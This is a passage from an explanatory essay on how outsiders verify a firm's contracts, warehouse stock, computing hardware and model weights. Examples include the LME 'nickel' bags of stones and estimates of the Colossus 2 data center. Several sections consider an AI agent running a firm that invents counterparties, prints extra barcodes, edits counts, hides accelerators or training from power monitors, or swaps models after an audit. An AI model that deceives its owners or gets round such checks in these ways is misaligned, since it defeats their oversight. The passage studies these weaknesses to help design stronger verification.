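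But the notice describes the collateral briefly, sometimes only as "all assets", and doesn't list individual invoices. Several factors can legitimately file notices against one company, so a searcher can't tell from them whether two factors bought the same invoice. The offices also index notices by the borrower's name, so a senior lender that searched for "First Brands" would not find a notice filed against one of James's companies. A lender to one of those companies could have searched for the seller's name, found the senior lenders' claims and asked for proof that they had released the stock.

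National Law Review recommends identifying each asset the same way across all of a borrower's lending programs. For invoices, every factor could send a register a fingerprint computed from the seller, the customer and the invoice number. A second factor that submitted the same fingerprint would learn that the invoice was already registered, without seeing the first factor's client list. The calculation should leave out the amount, because otherwise a seller could get a new fingerprint by changing $180 to $181. A seller could still invent a new invoice number, and then only the customer could confirm that no such invoice exists.

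European rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil) go further. Since 2014, both parties have had to report the details of each trade to a trade repository, normally by the next working day. The reports carry a common identifier so that repositories can compare them. If a fund leaves out a trade with a bank, the bank's report has no match. When a small company outside finance trades off-exchange with a bank, however, the bank generally reports for both, so there is no independent second report. American swap rules require a report from only one side.

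### What registers still miss

Most contracts need no filing. An unsecured loan, a guarantee of someone else's debt or a promise to buy steel for five years can commit a company to large payments without appearing in a register of security interests.

Registers also accept claims on things that don't exist. A factor can file a correct notice about invoices for sales that never took place, but its priority over other claimants is then worthless. Two-sided reporting would expose such an invoice only if the supposed customer had to report.

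Even two-sided reporting misses side letters, because it detects disagreement between the parties' reports, and both parties to a side letter want to keep it secret. Their later actions may reveal it. If the letter lets a customer return the goods, the auditor can look for payments that never arrive and goods returned after the year ends.

### A firm that signs thousands of small contracts

Suppose an AI-run firm lists 4,000 contracts, each with a different counterparty, and 80 of them are false. It has left 400 real contracts off the list, 100 with listed counterparties and 300 with unlisted ones. A checker picks 200 listed counterparties at random, and everyone replies honestly. The checker can ask each counterparty to confirm the listed contract, or ask for every contract it has with the firm.

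| Contracts | Number | Chance of finding at least one by asking about the listed contract | Chance of finding at least one by asking for every contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed but false | 80 | over 98% | over 98% |
| Unlisted, with a known counterparty | 100 | 0 | over 99% |
| Unlisted, with a stranger | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The first figure comes from the chance that all 200 replies miss the false contracts, about 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Writing to all 4,000 counterparties would find every false contract and, with the open question, all 100 unlisted contracts with known parties, but none of the other 300 unlisted contracts. If each of those 300 commits the firm to pay $500, the firm owes $150,000 that the replies would not reveal.

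The checker can find some of the counterparties missing from the contract list by comparing the list with the payees on the firm's bank statement. This won't reveal a contract until the firm pays something under it.

The owner could also give counterparties a reason to get their contracts into an outside register, by stating publicly that the agent may bind the firm only through contracts entered there. A counterparty that knew of this limit would have trouble arguing that the agent appeared to have authority to make an unregistered contract, so it would want to see its contract in the register before delivering anything. A counterparty that had never heard of the limit might still have a good claim.

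All this assumes that the counterparties are separate from the firm. Many may be AI agents, and an agent that can form a company during a chat can also form customers that confirm whatever it claims. First Brands allegedly did something similar using people instead of AI agents. Prosecutors say that James's companies were separate in name but had no independent business. A counterparty's copy therefore counts as independent only if someone other than the firm controls the counterparty. A checker can look at who owns it, who pays for its computing and who can change its stored files. If one hosting service stores both agents' copies and the firm's operator can edit them, the contract effectively has one holder. Even with separate owners, two agents that run on the same model may misread a clause in the same way.

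## Warehouse stock and the nickel that was stones

A bank balance is a debt the bank owes, so the bank's record largely determines how much there is. A pallet of tinned tomatoes exists whatever anyone writes about it. Any record of it is a description somebody made by looking at it, weighing it or reading its label, and that description may be wrong from the first day or become wrong overnight if someone takes half the tins.

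Storing goods with an outside warehouse still helps. A firm can't remove a pallet of its tomatoes without the warehouse's cooperation, and the warehouse has little reason to invent stock it will later have to hand over. But the warehouse has to return particular goods, whereas a bank can repay a depositor with any money it has. If the pallet turns out to hold something else, the owner has a claim for compensation instead of the goods.

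### What a warehouse checks

Traders on the London Metal Exchange (LME) buy and sell contracts for metals such as nickel and copper. Most never take delivery, but a buyer who holds a contract until it expires receives a warrant, a document that gives its holder title to a particular lot of metal in a warehouse the exchange has approved. The warehouse company issues the warrant, and the exchange relies on that company to vouch for the metal.

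An older version of the LME's *Warehousing Agreement* requires warehouse staff to weigh all metal, on scales that the company tests regularly, before they issue a warrant for it. They don't have to open a bundle unless there is some sign of a defect.

Nickel is harder to verify than most metals because much of it comes as briquettes, lumps about the size of barbecue charcoal, in sealed bags of about two tonnes. Warehouse and shipping companies typically check only that nobody has tampered with the seals, according to *JPMorgan's mystery 'nickel' rocks* (Farchy, Hunter, Cang and colleagues, 2023). They then issue receipts on a "said to contain" basis, meaning they don't vouch for the contents.

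### Nine warrants in Rotterdam

Around the beginning of 2023, the trading companies Trafigura and Stratton Metals bought nickel that had been stored under LME warrants in a Rotterdam warehouse run by Access World. Trafigura's bags went to New Orleans, where they turned out to have the wrong weight and contain stones, according to Bloomberg's *Trafigura bought some LME 'nickel' that was just bags of stones* (2023). Stratton received 12 tonnes of the same material.

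Access World then checked the rest of the warranted nickel at the site. The LME announced the result on 17 March in *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023). It had invalidated nine warrants, 0.14% of the 6,337 then live, because the metal was "non-conformant with the contract specifications". The notice does not mention stones, the tonnage or the owner. Those details came from the press. Kitco's *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023) put the amount at 54 tonnes, and Reuters and Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the warrants belonged to the American bank JPMorgan.

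The bags had apparently passed the one check that should have caught them. A bag of stones weighs much less than a bag of nickel of the same size, and the exchange said that the fault was evident from the weight, among other things. Access World had a record of weighing the material when it arrived several years earlier. That leaves two explanations:

- The bags held nickel on arrival, and someone later got into the warehouse and swapped it for stones. Access World leaned towards this explanation, according to Farchy and colleagues.
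- The bags held stones on arrival, and the warehouse did not weigh them properly.

Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* pointed out that the first explanation would be a laborious fraud against the warehouse and JPMorgan, and the second an alleged breach of duty by the warehouse. It expected Access World's own records to show what the company had done. I would give those records less weight, because under the second explanation the weighing record is false.

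Under either explanation, the stones went unnoticed because nobody weighed the bags again. Warehouses typically weighed bagged nickel only once, on entry, according to Engineering News' *LME to require warehouses to feel their nickel bags after heist*. JPMorgan could have gone on holding valid-looking warrants for years. Buyers, who had paid by weight, discovered the problem when they weighed the bags on scales that Access World did not control.

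### The worldwide inspection and the new rules

The exchange asked every approved warehouse company to inspect its bagged nickel. Staff checked the bags by weighing, scanning and kicking them. On 23 March the exchange reported that a 100% inspection had found no further irregularities (LME's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023)).

The warehouse companies did most of this work themselves, on stock they had already vouched for. The exchange's own inspectors tested samples alongside them, but it did not give the size of the samples, which matters when the faults are rare. If nine warrants out of 6,337 are bad and an inspector examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

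1 − (1 − n/6337)⁹

An inspector who checks 100 warrants at random has about a 13% chance of finding at least one bad one. The inspector would need to check about 470 for an even chance and about 1,800 for a 95% chance. Random sampling is a poor way to find a few bad lots, but an inspector who knows that they all came from one shipment can do much better. The exchange said that shipment details pointed to a single identifiable parcel.

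In its March notice the exchange also called its existing procedures for incoming metal robust, but two months later it tightened them. Engineering News reports that warehouses now have to test bags with magnets and metal detectors, and feel them from the outside to judge whether the contents are the right size and shape. They do some of these checks when nickel arrives and others when they issue or reissue a warrant. The exchange also asked them to weigh bags on the way out, for which Steinweg, another warehouse operator, lists a fee of €85 per truck or container in its *LME Rents, Charges and Procedures*.

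These tests should catch stones, but steel would probably pass. In a separate case, Trafigura recorded a $577 million loss on cargoes that should have held nickel but contained low-value materials such as carbon steel. Steel sticks to a magnet and sets off a metal detector, just as nickel does. It is slightly less dense, so a bag of steel briquettes with the right weight would be only a little fuller. Somebody has to open the bag and test the metal to tell the two apart reliably.

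Nickel already needs a certificate of analysis, which gives the results of a chemical test by the producer or an approved laboratory. The certificate applies to a bag only if the bag still holds the metal that was tested. The exchange is strengthening the link between certificate and metal for copper, where labels often fall off or get damaged. Under a decision of July 2026, it will require certificates for copper from 2028 and a permanent mark on the metal itself from 2030 (LME, 2026). Warehouses must also submit data on each lot when they issue a warrant, starting in December 2026. The decision describes warehouses as "custodians rather than originators of information".

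### When the register and the warehouse disagree

The exchange's daily stock figures are, for most purposes, copies of what warehouse companies report, so they are not an outside record. In February 2025 the report for Busan in South Korea showed 102 tonnes of nickel leaving and 102 tonnes arriving, although no metal moved. Someone had recorded pellets as bagged pellets, and LME's *Busan Stock Shape Correction* (2025) explained that the two entries corrected the mistake.

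In another error, staff at Access World mistakenly loaded 24 tonnes of nickel out of a Rotterdam warehouse between October and November 2022. According to Burton's *LME fines warehouse that stored fake nickel for 2022 mishap*, the exchange learned of it on 14 March 2023, after the company had commissioned an outside audit of its stock. The exchange fined Access World £60,000 but judged the company's storage controls at the time "comparable to peers and reasonable". It declined to comment on whether the mistake was connected to the stones.

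A visit can reveal what a register misses, as in the exchange's case against another company, Pac Global Services Spain. In January 2023 the exchange's inspectors went to the company's Rotterdam warehouse and found that the metal behind three nickel warrants had been deliberately moved to a facility the exchange had not approved. The exchange's register still listed the metal in the warehouse. According to LME's *Disciplinary Action* (2026), the company had told the contractor it hired to run the warehouse to inspect it as well, and nobody had kept written records of the inspections. In February 2025 the exchange also found copper under 62 of the company's warrants in an open yard in Taiwan. The company paid £250,000.

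In 2023 the exchange argued that its other metals were not vulnerable to the nickel problem because they are stored in clear view. Storing metal in clear view is a safeguard only if someone independent inspects it.

### How auditors count stock

Most stock sits on the firm's own premises rather than in an approved warehouse, so the firm both holds the stock and keeps the records of it. Auditors deal with this by going to see the stock. Under PCAOB's *AS 2510*, an auditor who gives an opinion without having observed the stock has the burden of justifying that opinion. If the quantities come only from a physical count, the auditor should ordinarily be present for the count.

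The firm's staff usually do the counting. The auditor watches whether they follow a sound method, then repeats part of the count in both directions, as with sales and card payments, looking on the shelves for items from the count sheet and on the sheet for items from the shelves. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* sets out this method in an earlier edition of the international standard, ISA 501. The auditor has to choose the items, because a manager could lead them to the shelves that are in order. It is also sensible to copy the count sheets before leaving, so that the firm can't change them unnoticed.

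An auditor who suspects fraud can arrive unannounced, or have every site counted at the same hour so that nobody can move goods between sites and have them counted twice. Opening boxes also helps, because a stack can be hollow in the middle.

Even a careful count leaves gaps:

- **Quality.** The auditor should look at the goods' physical condition, but can't see the purity of a metal or whether a phone still has a market. The first may need a laboratory, and the second is an estimate.
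- **Ownership.** Goods on the shelf may belong to a supplier who is waiting to be paid when they sell. The firm may also have pledged them twice, as prosecutors allege happened at First Brands.
- **The days between counts.** A count on 30 November says nothing directly about 31 December.

To cover the last gap, the auditor works forward from the count:

stock at year end = stock counted + goods received − goods shipped

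If the firm had 1,000 kettles on 30 November, then received 300 and shipped 450, it should have 850 at year end. If 100 of the kettles it claims to have received never came, it has only 750, but its books still show 850. The next count would reveal the difference, as would the carrier's delivery records, which list only 200 kettles arriving.

For goods in an outside warehouse, the auditor can ask the warehouse for written confirmation, much as they would ask a bank to confirm a balance. This is a good defence against forged receipts. In 2017 banks lost over $300 million after discovering fake receipts for nickel in Access World's Asian warehouses, which were outside the exchange's network. Asking the warehouses directly could have exposed the forgeries. It would not have exposed the stones stored as nickel, because Access World could have confirmed the nine warrants in good faith on any day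 before the buyers complained.

The American rule is among the PCAOB's oldest. According to Rehmann's *PCAOB pushes for modernized auditing standards for inventory* (2025), the rule has barely changed despite advances in how companies track stock, and the board was considering revisions.

### Stock that an AI-run firm counts for itself

Suppose an AI-run firm sells coffee machines from a rented shed and reports 5,000 in stock. Every night a robot reads the barcode on each carton and sends the total to the agent that writes the report. This count is probably more accurate than a year-end count by tired staff. But the robot counts barcodes, and the agent can print more of them. The agent also sets the robot's route and can edit the total before anyone else sees it.

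At a shop like Andon Market, where an agent hires the staff, the person counting the shelves depends on the firm for wages, so using a person doesn't by itself put the count outside the agent's control. A worker may still call the owner or refuse to lie, which a robot under the agent's control is less likely to do. The owner can make workers more likely to do so by giving them a contact outside the firm.

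The independence of a stock count depends partly on the checker controlling its date. An agent could order goods on approval just for the count, as it could borrow coins for a balance check, so the checker should choose the hour and the aisle with little notice and stop deliveries during the count.

The second is the sensor. A camera or scale records something physical, but its owner can aim it, recalibrate it or replace its software. The scales in the nickel warehouse belonged to the company whose work they were supposed to check. A sealed scale under a shelf, owned by an outsider, would be better, just as an electricity supplier owns and reads its customers' meters.

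The third question is who receives the reading first. If it goes through the firm's computers, the outsider gets only what the firm passes on. If the device signs each reading, the firm can't alter it unnoticed, but a camera pointed at a photograph of a full shelf will sign that picture too.

| How the firm's stock is counted | Who picks the time | Who owns the sensor | Who gets the reading first | What the firm could still fake |
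|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own robot scans barcodes nightly | The firm | The firm | The firm | Almost anything |
| Its worker films the shelves on a live call | The checker | The firm | The checker, through the firm's phone | The video, or the contents of the cartons |
| A lender's sealed scales weigh the shelves constantly | Nobody, since they never stop | The lender | The lender | Contents of the right weight |
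| A stocktaker hired by the checker opens cartons unannounced | The checker | The stocktaker | The checker | Who owns the goods |

On a live video call, a checker might ask the worker to hold up a card with a random number to prove that the video is not a recording. This was once a reasonable test, but software that generates video can now add the card.

A checker can also take delivery of some of the stock, which is how the stones were discovered. The checker picks 20 cartons by position, sends a carrier they chose to collect them, and opens them somewhere else. Like the transfers that EY requested from Wirecard, this requires the firm to produce the asset itself. It costs more than a photograph and proves only what was in those 20 cartons, though if they were chosen at random, it also gives weaker evidence about the rest.

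## Compute seen through chips, buildings and electricity

Accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models, are physical objects that a checker can count. But the checker learns nothing from the count about the work the accelerators do.

Suppose an AI-run firm makes three separate claims about its compute: it owns 40,000 accelerators, they run at full load, and they only answer customers' requests. Outsiders can check the number of accelerators fairly well and the load roughly, but they can seldom check what the accelerators compute unless the firm lets them install equipment or send inspectors.

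### Counting accelerators

Sales records are a good starting point because few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC fabricates almost all of them and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

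A chip maker's record of a sale is independent of the buyer, but it covers only the delivery. The buyer can resell the chips the next day or buy more second-hand.

Serial numbers let an inspector compare the machines in a building with the maker's list, provided the labels are on the right machines. According to US prosecutors, people accused of smuggling servers to China put real serial-number stickers on replicas, which were later used to fool a government audit (Fortune (2026)). So someone also has to test what is inside the machines. An inspector could pick servers at random, unplug them from the network and give them a computation, which an empty case can't perform.

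*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay there. It also describes a remote check, in which a chip answers messages from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 km away. Neither method needs new technology, but the remote check fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer in its place.

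The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the bill might become part of the Senate's annual defense bill.

### How outsiders estimated Colossus 2

Outsiders can also estimate hardware they aren't allowed to count. Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put its IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment, at 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed it at about 946 MW on 6 November, but by then Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken Colossus 2 with about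 1,037 MW.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center is a guide to the power used inside. Epoch identifies the cooling units in satellite images, counts their fans and measures their size. It then estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

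The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Outsiders can use satellite images to dispute an owner's claims without the owner's help. When Colossus 2 opened in January 2026, Musk spoke of 1 GW, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

The 946 MW figure, however, comes mostly from the company. In its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, SpaceX listed 110,000 processors using about 210 MW, another 110,000 using 220 MW, and a planned 220,000 or more using over 400 MW. Epoch multiplies the total, about 830 MW, by 1.14 to allow for the rest of the computing equipment, which gives 946 MW.

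The outside evidence served as a check on that total and on whether SpaceX had completed the last batch. By June the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough on-site generation for about 900 MW. Epoch considers estimates from chip counts more reliable than those from cooling equipment, but here the chip counts come from the owner.

Epoch says that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 MW. Where Epoch had reference figures, its cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of them, although Epoch tuned the model partly on those figures. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

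Estimates also go out of date. On 25 September Musk said that Colossus 2 had 550,000 accelerators (Heffernan, in *SpaceX*), 110,000 more than the S-1 figures add up to. At the S-1's power per chip, that many would need about 1,240 MW, which is still within Epoch's range, so Epoch's estimate neither confirms nor refutes his number. New buildings nearby are easy to photograph, but according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, nothing shows whether the racks are inside.

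Smaller sites are much harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites of about 10 MW or more, which is roughly 10,000 older H100 accelerators. Epoch estimates that its data center database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. An AI-run firm with a few hundred accelerators in a rented office would probably not appear in the database.

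### What an electricity meter can show

An electricity meter outside the firm's control is a check on how heavily the accelerators run. Suppose the meter reads a steady 100 MW. Part of this power goes to fans, pumps and electrical losses. If the site draws 1.25 times what its servers use, the servers get 80 MW. If each accelerator, with its share of the server, needs 1.4 kW at full load, the site can run at most

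100 MW / 1.25 / 1.4 kW ≈ 57,000 accelerators

at full load. It could hold more if some were idle. The 40,000 that the firm declared should draw

40,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.25 = 70 MW

That leaves 30 MW to explain. There are several possibilities:

- **Undeclared accelerators.** The firm may be running about 17,000 more of the same type.
- **Other equipment.** Ordinary servers may share the supply, or batteries may have been charging when the checker read the meter.
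- **A higher overhead.** Epoch's default ratio of total power to IT power is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. With 1.4, and Epoch's 1.14 for other computing equipment, the declared accelerators would draw about 89 MW.
- **Newer accelerators.** The firm may own a model that needs more power.

A newer model could account for the whole gap. The 1.4 kW figure suits an older site such as Colossus 1, where Heffernan's figures of more than 300 MW and more than 220,000 accelerators work out at about 1.4 kW each. In the S-1 figures for Colossus 2, Nvidia's GB200 takes about 1.9 kW and its GB300 about 2.0 kW. At 2.0 kW, the declared accelerators should draw

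40,000 × 2.0 kW × 1.25 = 100 MW

and nothing is missing. A firm with hidden accelerators would therefore like the checker to believe that it owns a more power-hungry model than it does. The checker has to settle the model first, from the maker's records or by inspection.

The checker also has to know what the firm counts as one accelerator. A GB200 unit contains two accelerators, but Epoch finds that companies quoting GB200 counts are usually counting single accelerators. A checker who misread the unit in the S-1 would be wrong by a factor of two.

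A grid meter also does not measure power that the firm generates itself. Colossus 2 ran on gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional utility, did not announce the data center's connection to the grid until around the start of December (Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but the TVA did not confirm a figure.

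Even the number of turbines was in dispute. According to the project tracker Cleanview, groups suing the company in April believed there were 33, the state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The counts may differ partly because they were made at different times. Measuring the whole power supply requires a meter on every source, including the batteries.

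Even a complete set of meters measures energy and not work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model the energy that a machine uses roughly as

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy for everything else. The meter gives only E. The operator can change r, for example through the number format in which the chip calculates, so the same reading can fit quite different amounts of work.

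One study used measurements on Nvidia A100 accelerators to calculate how much hidden work a normal-looking reading could conceal. Its cautious upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, and it found a way to hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. The upper limit falls to 0.059 times capacity if the checker can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions.

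The meter is better at exposing exaggerated claims about compute. If it shows that the site drew only 10 MW from all sources, the firm was not running 40,000 accelerators at full load, even if its agents reported that it was.

### What can be measured on and off the chip

An accelerator uses much the same arithmetic to train a new model as to answer a customer, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what work it is doing. Scher and Thiergart examine ways to find out, as do Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Both studies are about governments checking each other's AI projects, and they assume cheats with far more resources than most firms would have.

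Security features on a chip could log what it does or sign a statement of which software ran, which is called attested execution. Baker and colleagues think this could give the most detail, but some chips may not be secure enough and would need replacing. Outside the chip, network taps could copy the data that passes between accelerators, and sensors could record power draw. A checker could then re-run some of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the results match. Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs can also provide information.

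The studies largely agree about which methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart say that inspections could begin immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as ready to implement, but expect that operators will probably be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until there is substantial progress.

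Whistleblowing and interviews are less useful for checking an AI-run organization because they depend on employees, and such an organization may have very few. The staff at a shop like Andon Market could tell an interviewer about the shelves, but probably not what the agent's computing was for. Inspections are still possible, but an inspector can't tell what servers are computing by looking at them.

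Scher and Thiergart also suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of jobs and the checker verifies enough of them to show that too little computing time is left for a forbidden job. Over a 30-day month, 40,000 accelerators provide 28.8 million accelerator-hours. If the checker can verify 95% of these, the remaining 1.44 million equal 2,000 accelerators running all month. That is too little to train the largest models, so a checker worried only about such training could accept the gap, but it is plenty for an agent that wants to sell computing time on the side.

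Another of their suggestions is to limit what the hardware can do instead of observing it. Groups of 128 accelerators, for example, could have fast links within the group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text answers easily, but not the far larger flow of data needed to train a big model across many groups.

### Probes and network taps since 2025

Researchers have since tested some of the sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used an auditor-owned current probe on the power supply of a single accelerator. It covers 1,610 recordings of 17 openly available AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In 680 of the recordings, the operator tried to disguise the work.

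Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 while it did the work its operator had declared. Without using any examples of forbidden work, he then fitted a detector to flag anything different. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

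The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to the detector. The detector also depends on an accurate reference recording of the declared work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector may later miss training and give no sign of a problem. A checker therefore needs to control what the chip does during the recording as well as own the probe.

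Putting a probe on every accelerator would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried a single meter for a whole site. When thousands of accelerators train a model together, their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, roughly once a second. Power use has no such steady rhythm when accelerators answer requests. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

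The strongest disguise tested escaped detection over a full day in only 13% of runs, and in small-scale tests it required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. However, all the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that would compute a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data center. The checker would keep the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data and hand over selected pieces on request.

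The tap would be stronger than an ordinary deposited copy because it would observe the traffic itself, so the operator could not leave a message out before the fingerprint was made. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The tap would still miss a disk that someone carried out of the building, and it would not stop hidden work inside. The design is detailed, but nobody has reported building the device.

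*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies mainly on network taps, and requires guards and inspections to ensure the taps are properly installed. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one group builds such a system and another tries to defeat it. Lucid, which is involved in the project, cites an assessment that this kind of testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

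### Rented and owned hardware

Most AI-run firms will probably rent their computing from an outside cloud company. That company has to bill for its machines, so it normally records which account used them, for how long and how much data went in and out. It usually has no reason to record what they were used for. A customer who rents 1,000 accelerators for a week could get the same bill for answering requests, training a model or reselling the time.

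Large leases leave records too. Heffernan, citing press reports, says that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month, and that Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 accelerators. A checker can compare the rent with the hardware the tenant claims to have. But a fixed rent stays the same whether the accelerators run or sit idle.

| Fact to check | Rented hardware | Owned hardware |
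|---|---|---|
| How many accelerators | The lease or the bill | The maker's sales records, a physical count, satellite images of a large site |
| How heavily they run | The landlord's measurements, where it takes them | An electricity meter on every power source |
| What they compute | Usually no outside record | Usually no outside record |

A landlord could learn more from the chips' built-in counters, which measure things like power draw and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses these counters to tell training from other work without slowing the chips down. In their paper on data center power, Kimpson and colleagues report that this approach is 98.2% accurate, falling to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. Whether a landlord may read the counters and share the results depends on its contract with the tenant.

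An agent could also split its work among cloud companies, for example by renting 500 accelerators from each of 20, so that each company would see only a modest customer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument that outsiders could still detect this if each company classified its customers' work. The companies would also have to share the results with someone who could add them up. Without such a scheme, a checker has to find the cloud companies through the firm's bank statements, as with unlisted contracts, and will miss any account that someone else pays for.

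When an AI company runs its models in its parent company's data centers, the parent's usage records are not an outside source. Wirecard Bank's statements about Wirecard had the same problem, because Wirecard owned the bank.

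## Model weights and the problem of copies

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model responds to an input. An owner who tests a model before letting it sign contracts will later want to know whether the firm still uses that model. Chip counts and electricity meters can't show this, because the same chips can run any model that fits in their memory.

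A model's weights are a file. A trillion of them, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. Holding weights therefore gives a custodian much less control than holding money. A firm can't spend the money in its bank account without the bank, but if it gives an escrow company a copy of its model, it still has its own copy, which it can keep running, retrain or replace without the escrow company noticing.

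The deposit still has uses. If the firm fails, its customers can get the model from the escrow company and carry on, and in a dispute an outsider can test the actual file. But holding a copy gives the outsider no control over what the firm runs.

A firm that rents access to a model from an AI company never has the weights, and the AI company's bill shows which model the firm paid for. The bill is independent of the firm, but the AI company may have its own reasons to substitute something cheaper. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, and says that customers can't detect occasional substitution from the text alone.

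### What a deposited fingerprint proves

A fingerprint of the weights file is much easier to deposit than the file itself, because SHA-256, a common algorithm for computing fingerprints, returns 32 bytes for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a later match means that this exact file existed by the date of the deposit.

A match between a model file and its deposited fingerprint doesn't show that the firm uses the file. A firm could deposit the fingerprint of a well-behaved model, keep that file for inspections and run its business on another model. The match also doesn't show how many other versions exist, since the firm chooses which fingerprints to deposit.

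A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Changing one weight in a trillion alters the fingerprint as completely as switching to a different model does, so the checker can't tell whether the firm saved the weights in a more compact format or retrained the model to favor one supplier.

To measure the difference, the checker needs both files, or at least query access to both models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to work out which public models derive from which, using only the probabilities they assign to text. The method assumes that the checker has a list that includes every task on which developers fine-tuned the models. A firm hiding a version is unlikely to supply such a list.

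An agent's behavior also depends on more than its weights. If someone deletes "never pay an invoice above $5,000 without asking the owner" from its standing instructions, the fingerprint of the weights stays the same. Song's design fixes the hidden instructions along with the weights. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", and they want a registry to cover the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes), the rule for choosing each token, and the software version.

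Fingerprinting the weights isn't enough if a model is still in training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) also fingerprints the optimizer state, the values the training program carries from one step to the next, because two models with identical weights can develop differently if training resumes from different optimizer states.

Some firms will want to hide which model they use. If the model is public, anyone can compute its fingerprint and recognize it. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the fingerprint calculation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and could then quietly switch to an unaudited model. The commitment ties the company to one model, but customers also need evidence that this model produced their answers.

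### Attested execution

Hardware can supply some of that evidence. When a suitable machine starts, its processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). An outsider can check the signature and see which software started. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that then fingerprints the weights and signs the result together with a fresh number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. If this fingerprint matches the deposited one, the outsider has linked the deposited file to a running machine.

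The link depends on the software that fingerprints the file and runs it. A program written to fingerprint one file and run another would still produce valid signatures, so someone independent has to read the program before anyone relies on the signatures.

The machine has to run in a confidential mode that encrypts data as it moves between chips, which slows it down. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on Nvidia's B200 accelerators, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured it on an older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

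| Test | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, well-configured software | Under 1% to about 3% |
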